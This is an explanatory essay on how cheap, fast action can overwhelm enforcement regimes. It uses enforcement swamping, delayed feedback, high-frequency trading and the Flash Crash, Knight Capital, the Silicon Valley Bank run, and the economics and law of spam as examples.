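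The single officer could manage by starting at the front of the car park every day. The first 100 drivers would be certain to get a ticket and would learn to park elsewhere. As the front spaces emptied, the same 100 tickets would reach further back. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), Kleiman's short account of later work with Beau Kilmer, illustrates this strategy with two people. Complying costs Al and Bob $10 each, and the penalty for breaking the rule is $15, but the authority can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, less than the cost of complying, so both break it. If the authority announces that it will punish Al first, Al complies. Bob is then certain to be punished if he breaks the rule, so he complies too.

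This helps premise 4, because a swamped regime that has broken down may still recover with few extra resources if the office changes the order in which it handles cases. Kleiman cites HOPE, a probation programme, and a drug crackdown in High Point as evidence that this can work in practice. Timing still matters, though. Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman (2016), in *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, show in simple models that the same enforcement effort does more before an illicit market has grown than afterwards.

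Galbiati and Zanella (2012) estimated the strength of this feedback from audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy, where tax evasion by some ties up local auditors and makes evasion safer for others. They found a multiplier of about 3, meaning that a shock that at first raised concealed income by one euro on average would end up raising it by about three, as if each round of reactions were two-thirds as large as the last. The feedback was strong, but it faded out and did not tip everyone into evasion. It also lasted only as long as the tax authorities left their audit resources unchanged. Theoretical work identifies the same condition. Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, find that several stable states arise naturally when an authority fixes its resources in advance and cannot raise them later.

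In the numerical example, offenders have no conscience and know the odds exactly. In reality, most people would not steal even if it were safe. Kleiman assumes only that offenders respond somewhat to risk, and he expects them to notice changes late. The shift is also more gradual if some people gain more from an offence than others. Investigators can concentrate on the worst offenders, and a legislature can hire more investigators or raise the penalty. But in the example, the penalty would have to exceed $200 to end universal offending.

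One of Kleiman's reassurances is less convincing now. He admits that after the extra officers leave, all 1,000 commuters could overwhelm the remaining one by parking illegally on the same day, but he thinks this unlikely unless they meet or conspire. That assumes violations happen at a human pace, with one car per commuter. A single person with the right software could post 6,000 fake reviews in a night without consulting anyone. The office could still cope if one investigation exposed all 6,000 and the penalty rose with the number of reviews. It would have a harder time if each review seemed to come from a different person.

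### Corrections that arrive late

An institution can also fail because of speed alone, even when it has only one thing to watch. *The shower equation* (Budd, 2021) starts with someone in a cold shower who turns up the hot tap, feels no change because the hot water is still in the pipes, and turns it up further. The water becomes far too hot, so the person turns it down, again too far.

In the equation, the temperature changes at a rate of *k* times the error the person felt *d* minutes ago, in the direction that would reduce that error. *k* measures how hard the person corrects. If *k* is 1 per minute, an error of ten degrees changes the temperature by ten degrees a minute.

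Whether the shower settles depends only on *k* times *d*. Below about 0.37, the temperature approaches the target smoothly. Between 0.37 and about 1.57, it overshoots but the swings die away, and above 1.57 the swings grow. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the exact boundaries as 1/*e* and π/2, and adds that at π/2 the swings can continue forever at the same size.

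The same equation roughly describes a market supervisor trying to bring a price of $110 back to $100, with *k* at 1 per minute. If the supervisor's information is one minute old, the screen shows $110 for the whole first minute, and the supervisor pushes the price down by $10. The price is now $100, but the screen is only starting to show the fall, so the supervisor keeps pushing. The price reaches a low of $95 after two minutes, then swings above and below $100, and each dip is soon less than a quarter as deep as the one before.

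If the information is two minutes old, the price passes $100 after one minute, reaches $90 after two and bottoms out at $85 after three. The supervisor has turned a $10 error into a $15 one, and eventually each dip is nearly twice as deep as the one before. The two cases differ only in the delay, not in the supervisor's skill or effort.

The limit of 1.57 comes from the case in which the swings neither grow nor fade. Michiels shows in *Delays effects in dynamical systems and networks* that one full swing then takes 2π/*k* minutes and that the delay is a quarter of that, or π/(2*k*). For *k* = 1, the delay is 1.57 minutes. A gradual speed-up can therefore pass this limit unnoticed by anyone who looks only at averages. With a fixed delay of one minute, the price still settles when a supervisor has to correct at a rate of 1.5 per minute, but the swings grow at a rate of 1.6.

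Hiring more supervisors cannot shorten the delay, and if they all push against the same outdated price, *k* rises and the swings get worse. Late correction therefore leads to a qualitative break more directly than a backlog does. It is also the mechanism to consider for events like the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes.

Some remedies do not require faster people. The supervisor can make gentler corrections, though the error then lasts longer. Someone who knows the shower's delay can also allow for the hot water already in the pipes. Michiels shows that such a prediction cancels the delay completely, but only while the model behind it is exact. The limits are tighter for a system whose errors grow by themselves when nobody intervenes, as a market's might in a panic.

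In a real market the swings cannot grow forever, because traders leave or somebody halts trading. Real delays also vary, and signals that arrive early can make up for others that arrive late, so a market may be more stable than the equation predicts. According to *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009), a system with a mixture of delays is stable whenever the same system with one fixed delay of the same average length would be.

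### When a losing offer starts to pay

The last mechanism explains why offences or messages might multiply. Sending one more message is profitable when the response rate times the value of a response exceeds the cost of sending it.

If a sale is worth $50 to the sender and a letter costs 50 cents, at least one recipient in 100 has to buy for the mailing to break even. At a thousandth of a cent per electronic message, one in five million is enough.

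Take a dubious offer that one person in 10,000 accepts. Each message brings in half a cent on average, so a million letters would earn $5,000 and cost $500,000. The price of sending could fall from 50 cents to 10 cents and then to one cent, and still nobody would make the offer. Once it drops below half a cent, the sender has a reason to write to every address on the list, because each additional message pays as well. A smooth fall in cost has moved the volume from zero to a million. At a thousandth of a cent, the million messages cost $10. (Researchers have measured far lower response rates for real spam.)

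Postage limited fraud by mail, although no fraud statute mentions it, much as the cost of police labour once limited surveillance. Without postage, the law has to deter fraud by adding an expected penalty to the sender's costs. For this offer, the expected penalty has to exceed half a cent per message. A $50 penalty would have to follow more than one message in 10,000, or more than 100 penalties for a million messages and 100,000 for a billion. Cheap sending can therefore swamp enforcement, and the resulting complaints can arrive faster than an office can work through its queue.

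Senders don't count the losses they impose on everyone else. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in roughly $200 million worldwide. An activity can therefore be worth starting for the people who earn from it even if it costs others a hundred times as much.

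In practice the response rate does not stay fixed. Recipients learn to ignore an offer, rival senders compete for the same few buyers, and filters block some of the messages. In this example, a filter must stop 99.8 percent of the messages just to bring the sender down to breaking even. People may also abandon a medium full of junk, which makes the junk less valuable but also hurts honest senders. Start-up costs, such as buying a list of addresses, can keep small senders out. Hiring more investigators works only if it raises the sender's expected costs.

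### Telling the mechanisms apart

All four can look like the same surge of problems to the people who run an office. The office's records may still show which one is the cause, which matters because the remedies differ.

| Mechanism | Sign in the records | What happens if the original cause goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | The number of cases closed each day stays level while open cases get older | The backlog shrinks at the rate of the spare capacity |
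| Enforcement swamping | The number of punishments stays level while offences rise | Offences stay high |
| Late correction | The error changes direction regularly, with a full swing lasting about four delays | The swings continue |
| Cost threshold | Volume jumps after the cost falls, mostly in acts that rarely succeed | Volume drops when the cost goes back up |

Swamping and a cost threshold are the hardest pair to tell apart, since both produce a jump in offences. One test is a short, heavy crackdown. If offences stay low after the extra officers leave, the offenders' numbers had been protecting them. If offences return at once, the risk is probably worth taking even for a lone offender. Adding staff can similarly distinguish a backlog from late correction, because it shortens a backlog but may make late correction worse.

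An overloaded office's records could also show complaints falling while offences rise, because victims who expect no response may stop reporting. The office would need an independent count of offences, for example from a survey of victims or from investigators posing as customers.

The most important difference for premise 4 is how much warning each mechanism gives. A registry manager who tracks waiting times will see them climb well before arrivals reach capacity. A supervisor may notice that price swings take longer to die away. Falling costs are usually public, although it may be hard to guess which offers will become profitable. Swamping can come with no warning in the case records. On the day before the rumour, an office with 20,000 potential offenders and an office with 2,000 could both have no cases on record.

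## High-frequency trading and the time available to react

Share markets are the best-documented case of mistakes being corrected too late, because exchanges record orders to a fraction of a second. Between the 1990s and 2010, computers took over most of the trading that people had done on exchange floors and by telephone. The laws against fraud and manipulation stayed in place, but people no longer had time to notice a mistake and stop it.

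### First come, first served

Most exchanges run a continuous order book, a list of orders to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. Suppose the best bid for a share is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02. The two-cent gap is the spread. A seller can accept the $10.00 bid immediately or add an offer at $10.01 and wait. If two people bid the same price, whoever bid first trades first. The exchange's computer handles new orders and cancellations one at a time, as soon as they arrive.

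Firms called market makers keep both a bid and an offer in the book and earn the spread when others trade with them. Many are now high-frequency traders, whose computers replace these quotes thousands of times a day.

Electronic exchanges inherited the first-come, first-served rule from the trading floor. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) point out in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that computers apply it far more literally than people did. Two brokers who shouted at nearly the same moment more or less tied, but a computer always puts one order ahead of the other.

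Market supervision also relied on events moving at a human pace. After October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6 percent in a day, American exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. They first halted trading in October 1997, according to *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), which the head of the Chicago futures exchange company CME Group gave to regulators. By 2010 the triggers were falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the Dow, but a 10 percent fall after 2:30 p.m. did not halt trading.

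Those settings suit a panic that builds over hours. After smaller accidents, exchanges cancelled "clearly erroneous" trades. To find out what had happened on a bad trading day, regulators asked each exchange for its records.

### A race too fast to see

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the continuous order book is a flawed design once computers use it. Their evidence comes from two securities that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The E-mini is a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY is a fund whose shares trade in and around New York. Both follow the same index, so their prices should move together, and they do so almost perfectly over a day, an hour or a minute.

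Over very short periods, the two securities' prices hardly move together at all. The 2013 draft by Budish, Cramton and Shim puts the median correlation between their price changes in 2011 at 0.0923 over ten milliseconds and 0.0073 over one millisecond, where 1 means lockstep and 0 means no relation. This is partly because light takes about four milliseconds to travel between Chicago and New York, but the correlation stays close to zero however one allows for that delay. The rest is due to the market's design, since each security has its own order book and nothing makes the two prices change at the same instant.

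At 1:51:39.590 p.m. Chicago time on August 9, 2011, for example, the E-mini had just jumped about 2.5 index points and SPY had not yet reacted. Anyone fast enough could buy SPY at the old price, sell the E-mini at the new one and keep the difference. Such chances came up about a thousand times a day on average and were worth around $75 million a year.

Competition normally erodes easy profits like these, but here it only shortened the time available to collect them. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011 (a blink takes about 400), yet the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, which is $4 on one E-mini contract. Firms spent heavily to keep up. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within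 three years microwave links had cut it to 8.5 and made the cable obsolete.

Market makers bear the cost first. When the E-mini jumps, a firm with an old offer in the SPY book tries to cancel it while its rivals try to buy, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. If six equally fast firms are in the race, the market maker loses five times in six, even though it learned the news when the others did. It makes up the loss by quoting a wider spread, so ordinary investors ultimately pay for the cables. All the firms would be better off if none bought faster equipment, but any firm that stopped on its own would lose more races.

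Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval (a tenth of a second in the published article) and then match them all at the single price where supply meets demand. Few human investors would notice the change, but a firm one millisecond faster than its rivals would benefit only if news arrived in the last millisecond of the interval, so its advantage would be worth about a hundredth as much. When several firms saw the news in time, they would have to outbid one another, which would move the price to its new level without rewarding the fastest.

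The large exchanges have not taken up the idea. Taiwan's stock exchange did the opposite in March 2020, replacing auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading. IEX, an American exchange that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 2016, uses a milder remedy, delaying incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.

Until recently nobody could measure the race across a whole market, because ordinary trading records leave out failed attempts to buy or cancel. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message, including those failed attempts, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. Traders raced over shares in a typical FTSE 100 company 537 times a day, or about once a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. Trades made in races accounted for about 22 percent of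 trading volume, and six firms won 82 percent of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2, but the three economists estimate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. They also estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets, though this figure is rough because it is extrapolated from one exchange. The races cost an investor about 50 pence on £10,000 of shares.

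In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the loser's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead. The exchange therefore cannot always apply its first-come, first-served rule fairly when messages arrive so close together.

This meets the test for a qualitative break, at least in the part of trading that consists of races. Exchanges use time priority to reward traders who are early to offer a good price. The rule still covers every order, but in a race it mostly rewards fast equipment, and hiring more exchange staff would not change that. The damage is modest, though, which shows that a regime can break in this sense without causing a disaster.

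### May 6, 2010

The Flash Crash is the disaster people usually have in mind. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated it together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects their findings. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) quotes the report's account of the main sequence of events.

Share prices had been slipping all day, partly because of worry about Greece's finances. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told the Senate that the Dow was down about 1.5 percent by 2 p.m. At 2:32 an investment company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its staff had set the program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

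High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and soon resold them, largely to each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. Heavy volume normally means that a market can absorb more selling, but here the traders were passing the same contracts back and forth.

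By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. In the last moments, according to Donohue, the E-mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second. The final six points took five milliseconds, as the fall triggered stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level.

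At that point a safeguard in the CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. People could still enter orders, but none would execute. Trading resumed at a slightly higher price, which rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. In the late-correction model, the pause held the price still while slower buyers had time to respond.

Share exchanges had no common safeguard of this kind. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, a consulting company, at 2:46:10, but orders went to other venues that had not. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The one-cent bid was a "stub quote", a placeholder that a market maker had entered to meet a duty to keep a bid in the order book, without expecting anyone to accept it. At one point, somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple.

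More than 98 percent of the two billion shares that changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00 traded within 10 percent of their 2:40 price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60 percent away from the 2:40 price. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled those trades after the market closed. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price bore the loss, because that sale was within the 60 percent limit.

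The market-wide circuit breakers did not trip. The Dow fell by just under 10 percent, and at that time of day even a 10 percent fall would not have tripped them.

The crash took about four and a half minutes. The two staffs published preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings on September 30, 147 days after the event. An advisory committee made its recommendations in February 2011. One reason for the wait was that no regulator had a single record of orders across all the markets, so investigators had to collect records from each venue and reconcile them.

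### Who or what caused it

The official explanation was a very large, careless sale made when traders were already nervous. Donohue told regulators that the CME's markets had "functioned properly" and blamed inconsistent rules among share exchanges for the worst of the damage. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the behaviour of Accenture's shares supports his claim about the exchanges' rules.

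Kirilenko and colleagues studied how different groups traded the E-mini that day and on the three days before. In slides for an early version of *The Flash Crash*, the researchers classed only 16 of the day's 15,422 traders as high-frequency traders. The published study found that these traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell, buying for a short time and then selling. They had no duty to do anything else. So they didn't start the crash, but the market couldn't rely on them to absorb a big sale because they never held much for long.

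In April 2015 American authorities offered another cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with using software to fill the E-mini order book with large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, misleads other traders about how many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

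Sarao's guilty plea did not settle whether he had caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a working paper also called *The Flash Crash*, examined the whole E-mini order book millisecond by millisecond. They found an unusually large volume of sell orders well away from the current price in the hour before the crash, which fits the accusation. But on the other days they examined, orders that far away had little or no effect on later prices. They concluded that Sarao was probably not a necessary cause of the crash and could not have foreseen it. They preferred the official explanation, and built a simulation in which a large sale made while traders are nervous produces a similar collapse.

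No one can be certain whether Sarao's orders contributed to the 2010 flash crash, because nobody can rerun the day and the code that other firms' computers were running is secret. If some of those programs looked for sell orders deep in the order book, his could have mattered.

The five-second pause may not fully explain the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of SPY trades had been reaching the market later and later since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry a label marking them late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could no longer trust their data and come back when they could. The pause could then have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. The three researchers call this idea preliminary.

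The dispute matters for the degree-only argument. If Sarao caused the crash, the law already prohibited what he did, and the authorities acted five years late. In June 2010, CME staff had reviewed that hour's trading, which included more than three million messages, and reported no sign of illegal activity. If Waddell & Reed's sale caused the crash, nobody may have broken a rule, since selling a lot of contracts quickly is legal. A supervisor could not have stepped in during the last half second in either case.

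### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A second accident showed that the problem can arise over minutes as well as milliseconds. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American brokers, began trading with new code that its staff had installed incorrectly. The mistake reactivated an old function that could not recognise when an order had already been filled. The SEC (2013) found that in the first 45 minutes Knight's system sent out more than four million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

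Forty-five minutes was long enough for Knight's staff to react, but their reaction made the problem worse. Without knowing the cause, they removed the new code from seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the faulty old function there as well.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, perhaps because Knight had never meant such emails to be alerts. A better-run firm might have avoided this, so speed was only part of the problem. But speed made an ordinary mistake far more expensive. A clerk who kept filling the same order by hand would have made a few dozen bad trades before a colleague asked what was going on.

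The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already covered Knight's conduct. It requires brokers to place automatic checks between their computers and the market. Knight had no check, for instance, that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders customers had placed. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

The penalty was about a fortieth of Knight's loss and came more than 14 months after it. It probably added little to the firm's wish to avoid a repeat. A rule like this protects the market only if the automatic check works in the first seconds, so examining brokers' systems beforehand probably matters more than punishing the brokers afterwards.

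### The repairs

Regulators responded to the Flash Crash mostly by writing rules that computers apply without waiting for anyone's decision.

| Repair | SEC adopted or approved it | First in use |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute pauses in single shares | June 2010 | June 2010 |
| Market access rule | November 2010 | July 2011 |
| Price bands | May 2012 | April 2013 |
| New market-wide circuit breakers | May 2012 | April 2013 |
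| Consolidated Audit Trail | July 2012 | June 2020 |
| Regulation SCI, on exchanges' computer systems | November 2014 | November 2015 |

The pauses introduced in June 2010 stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. They applied to every venue, so sellers could no longer avoid them by trading elsewhere, as Accenture's sellers had done. But such a pause starts only after a bad trade has taken place, whereas the price bands that replaced it prevent the trade. An exchange may not execute an order outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

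The new market-wide circuit breakers are more sensitive than the old ones and use a broader index, the S&P 500, with triggers at declines of 7, 13 and 20 percent. They halted trading four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States. Each halt lasted 15 minutes, and trading resumed without the absurd prices of 2010, although nobody can say what would have happened without the halts.

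Automatic rules can also cause trouble. Donohue warned in 2010 that pausing individual shares would make it difficult to price funds and futures based on hundreds of them. On August 24, 2015, after Chinese shares fell sharply, the price bands led to 1,278 pauses in 471 securities. Many of the securities were funds whose prices had fallen well below the value of the shares they held, and the many pauses made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

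Regulation SCI requires exchanges and other important venues to test their systems, keep backups and report failures. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal to extend it to more firms.

The Consolidated Audit Trail was meant to fix the problem that had held investigators up for 147 days. It is a database that tracks every order in American shares and options from start to finish. The SEC required the exchanges to build it in 2012, but brokers did not begin reporting to it until 2020. It has since become the most contested of the repairs. In its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), published in April, the SEC asked the public whether to change the system, for reasons that included cost, privacy and cybersecurity.

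On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule and run the database itself with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers would still report substantially the same information, and the agency expects to save more than $100 million a year. It had already stopped collecting information that identifies individual investors. SEC chair Paul Atkins has said the costs "ballooned beyond belief". The proposal would therefore keep the repair but change who controls it and who pays for it. Depending on Congress for annual funding may make the database's future less secure.

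According to XBRL International's *SEC moves to rescind core Regulation NMS rules* (2026), the SEC proposed in June 2026 to drop its 2005 order protection rule, which makes venues send orders to whichever venue shows the best price. Changing how orders move between venues could affect the next crash, because much of the damage in 2010 happened after orders left one exchange for another.

### The case for fast trading

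Despite what happened to Accenture and Knight, computers made markets better for most investors on most days. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a report submitted to the SEC, explains how electronic market makers displaced traditional dealers by charging investors less to trade, and warns that clumsy regulation could reverse the gain. Fast traders can also make prices more accurate. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites research by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, who found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors.

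The critics accept much of this. In their 2013 draft, Budish, Cramton and Shim say they think spreads are wider than they need to be, but not wider than before electronic trading. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from people to computers brought clear savings, but add that most of the fall in trading costs came from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, when traders were still competing over milliseconds or longer. If so, investors' savings came mainly from automation, and very little came from the later race over millionths of a second.

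The laws against manipulation also remained effective. In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia, a trader whose program placed and cancelled large orders within a fraction of a second, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2020 JPMorgan paid $920 million to settle charges that its traders had spoofed the markets for metals and government bonds. None of these defendants avoided liability by arguing that a computer had placed the orders. Prosecutors could use the exchanges' detailed records to show a pattern of cancellations that would have been hard to prove on a noisy trading floor.

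Coscia's conviction only partly supports the argument that existing rules are enough, because Congress had prohibited spoofing in futures markets by name in July 2010. His was the first criminal conviction under that provision. A court might have reached the same result under the general ban on manipulation, but prosecutors would have had to prove more.

### A bank run without algorithms

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 suggests that fast transactions alone can cause such problems, even when people make all the decisions.

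The bank lent to technology start-ups and held their cash, most of it above the deposit insurance limit. On March 8 it announced a loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise money. Investors and founders messaged one another and told their firms to withdraw their money. On March 9 customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits, and by the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more. Regulators closed the bank that day. In 2008, Washington Mutual's customers took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion before that bank failed.

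As in any bank run, frightened people rather than an algorithm decided that the bank was unsafe. But they no longer had to stand in a queue, and they could hear about each other's fears within minutes.

The main international rule on bank liquidity requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Basel Committee, the group of regulators that wrote the rule, chose 30 days because it assumed managers and supervisors could take corrective action by then. Regulators rarely state so openly how fast they assume people can react. The committee also assumed that companies would withdraw 40 percent of their ordinary uninsured deposits over the month, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's customers tried to withdraw about 85 percent of all deposits in two days.

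One weakness of the comparison is that the rule did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank, because the Federal Reserve had exempted banks of its type in 2019. The Fed later estimated that under the earlier requirements the bank would have been about 9 percent short of liquid assets in December 2022, so the old rule might have forced it to hold more cash or drawn attention to its problems sooner. The run shows that a 30-day plan can be too slow, but not that the rule would have been useless.

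With both the bank and the E-mini, correcting the problem takes longer than the damage does, but the remedies differ. An exchange can stop trading for five seconds with almost no harm to anyone, but a bank that stops paying out, even for an afternoon, confirms its customers' fears and may leave companies unable to pay their staff. Regulators therefore have to act before a run, by making banks hold more cash or arrange emergency loans from the central bank.

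### Which premises held

Premise 1, that people already performed these acts, held in all these cases. Traders bought, sold and cancelled, and depositors withdrew their money. Someone who worked on a trading floor in 1980 would have understood what Sarao was doing with his fake orders.

Premise 2 held for fraud and manipulation, where the speed of a false order makes no difference to the offence, but not for time priority. That rule's wording is technology-neutral, yet its effect changed completely once a few millionths of a second could decide which order came first.

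Premise 3 failed mainly at the correction stage. When a price falls six points in five milliseconds, an exchange with 10,000 supervisors is no better off than one with ten. In Wall Street's paperwork crisis of the late 1960s, clerks could not process trades quickly enough, but here no amount of clerical work would have helped. Detection and judgment became slow and expensive but do not seem to have failed, since investigators reconstructed the crash and courts convicted spoofers.

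Premise 4 is harder to assess, because the repairs worked reasonably well but were not the kind that defenders of existing rules usually have in mind. The five-minute pause came from detailed rules that regulators wrote for one industry, rather than from judges applying general principles to a new case. Those rules specify times and percentages, and regulators will have to keep adjusting them. Regulators also had advantages that are rare elsewhere. All the trading passed through a small number of licensed venues, which the SEC could order to change their software, and the firms that ran those venues also wanted the problem solved.

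## Spam and the cost of each message

After the Flash Crash, regulators could give orders to a few licensed exchanges, but email has no equivalent. Anyone can run a mail server without a licence, and many senders of spam (unsolicited bulk messages) break the rules on purpose. Reaction time matters less than in a market crash because one junk message does almost no harm. Spam does its damage through volume, which grows easily because each extra message costs the sender so little.

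No American statute limited how many letters advertisers could send to strangers, but the cost of printing, addressing and postage did. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) cites estimates that a thousand advertising letters cost between $250 and $1,000 to produce and deliver, and that about 2 percent of recipients responded. Even at the lower price, each response cost the advertiser about $12.50. A firm that wrote to millions of people with no interest in its product would soon have run out of money.

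### Early spam and the first laws

In May 1978 Gary Thuerk, a marketing manager at Digital Equipment Corporation, invited people on the American west coast to see a new computer. He sent the invitation over the Arpanet, the military-funded network that preceded the internet, after a colleague typed in about 400 addresses from its printed directory. Recipients complained, and the agency that ran the network told the company that the network was for government business only. An existing rule covered the message, and one office could enforce it with a telephone call.

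By April 1994, senders no longer needed anyone to type the addresses. Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, immigration lawyers in Arizona, used a short program to advertise their help with the US residence permit lottery on about 6,000 Usenet newsgroups (public discussion boards). Angry replies repeatedly crashed their internet provider's computers, and the provider closed their account. The couple later claimed the advertisement earned them $100,000. Existing rules applied here too, but only in 1997, when Tennessee disbarred Canter, partly for breaking its rules on lawyers' advertising.

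Nevada passed the first state law on spam in 1997, and more than 30 states had one by the end of 2003. Washington's law banned false sender information and misleading subject lines. In 1998 the state sued Jason Heckel, an Oregon man who sent between 100,000 and a million messages a week to sell a $39.95 booklet on making money online. He sold 30 to 50 copies a month, which would not have come close to covering the postage on that many letters. The state's highest court did not rule that the law was constitutional until 2001.

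California went further and banned commercial email to people who had not agreed to receive it. The ban never took effect because in December 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which replaced most state rules on commercial email and left only those against deception.

The CAN-SPAM Act allows a company to send unsolicited commercial email to anyone until that person asks it to stop. According to the Federal Trade Commission's guide for businesses, each message must have accurate sender information and an honest subject line. It must also disclose that it is an advertisement, give a postal address and explain how to opt out. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out request and may not charge for it or sell the address. A company that hires someone else to send its messages remains responsible for them.

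Fines can reach $53,088 per message, and people who send spam through hijacked computers can go to prison. Most of the act applies even to a single email, but some of its criminal provisions cover only "multiple" messages, which means more than 100 in a day, 1,000 in a month or 10,000 in a year. Congress evidently thought that sending more messages could make the offence more serious.

The FTC is the main enforcer of the CAN-SPAM Act. State attorneys general and internet providers can also sue, but ordinary recipients cannot. These cases work best against companies with a known address. Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026) gives the largest FTC penalty under the act as $2.95 million, which the security-camera company Verkada agreed to pay in 2024. Winning in court against career spammers often achieved little. In 2008 a federal judge ordered Adam Guerbuez, a Canadian, to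 pay Facebook $873 million for more than four million spam messages, and Guerbuez declared bankruptcy.

### The do-not-email registry

Congress had also told the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, hoping to repeat the success of the do-not-call registry, which opened in 2003 and required telemarketers to check it before calling. In June 2004 the agency advised against the idea.

The Federal Trade Commission's *National Do Not Email Registry* (2004) gives the reasons against creating such a registry. The report drew on interviews with more than 80 people, data from seven large internet providers and advice from three computer scientists. Spammers would use a registry to check which addresses on their own lists were live. Marking children's accounts so that honest marketers could avoid them would also help predators find them.

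The FTC also could not have punished people who misused the list. When one mail server passes a message to another, only the recipient's address has to be accurate, so the sender can invent everything else. Most telemarketers, by contrast, were identifiable companies that paid for their calls. The Federal Trade Commission (2004) therefore told Congress that a registry would fail to reduce spam and might increase it.

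The report also discussed charging senders for email, much like postage. This would directly address the low cost of sending spam, but nobody had settled who should pay, how much, or who would collect the money, and it would have required deeper changes to how email works. The FTC preferred authentication, which checks that a message comes from the internet domain it names. The agency would let companies develop a standard first and consider imposing one if they failed.

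### Twenty-eight sales

In 2008 there was still no good public measurement of how often spam led to a sale. Kanich and colleagues made one by joining Storm, a spam-sending botnet, which is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Storm's operators sent instructions to the infected computers through intermediary computers, and the researchers ran eight of the intermediaries. They altered the instructions so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of Storm's websites. This did not increase the amount of spam people received.

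One of the copied sites was an online pharmacy. Visitors could fill a basket, but the checkout button led to an error page. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

| Stage | Pharmacy messages, March 21 to April 15, 2008 |
|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

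There was one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 sales totaled $2,731.88, or less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Sending the same number of letters would have cost at least $87 million.

The researchers' eight machines handled about 1.5 percent of Storm's network, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign earned around $7,000 a day. Commercial spam delivery cost a little under $80 per million messages, about ten times what the messages earned. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's owners probably ran the campaign themselves, which made the cost of one more message close to zero. The researchers warned against applying their rates to other campaigns, and they could not confirm that the 28 visitors would have completed their purchases.

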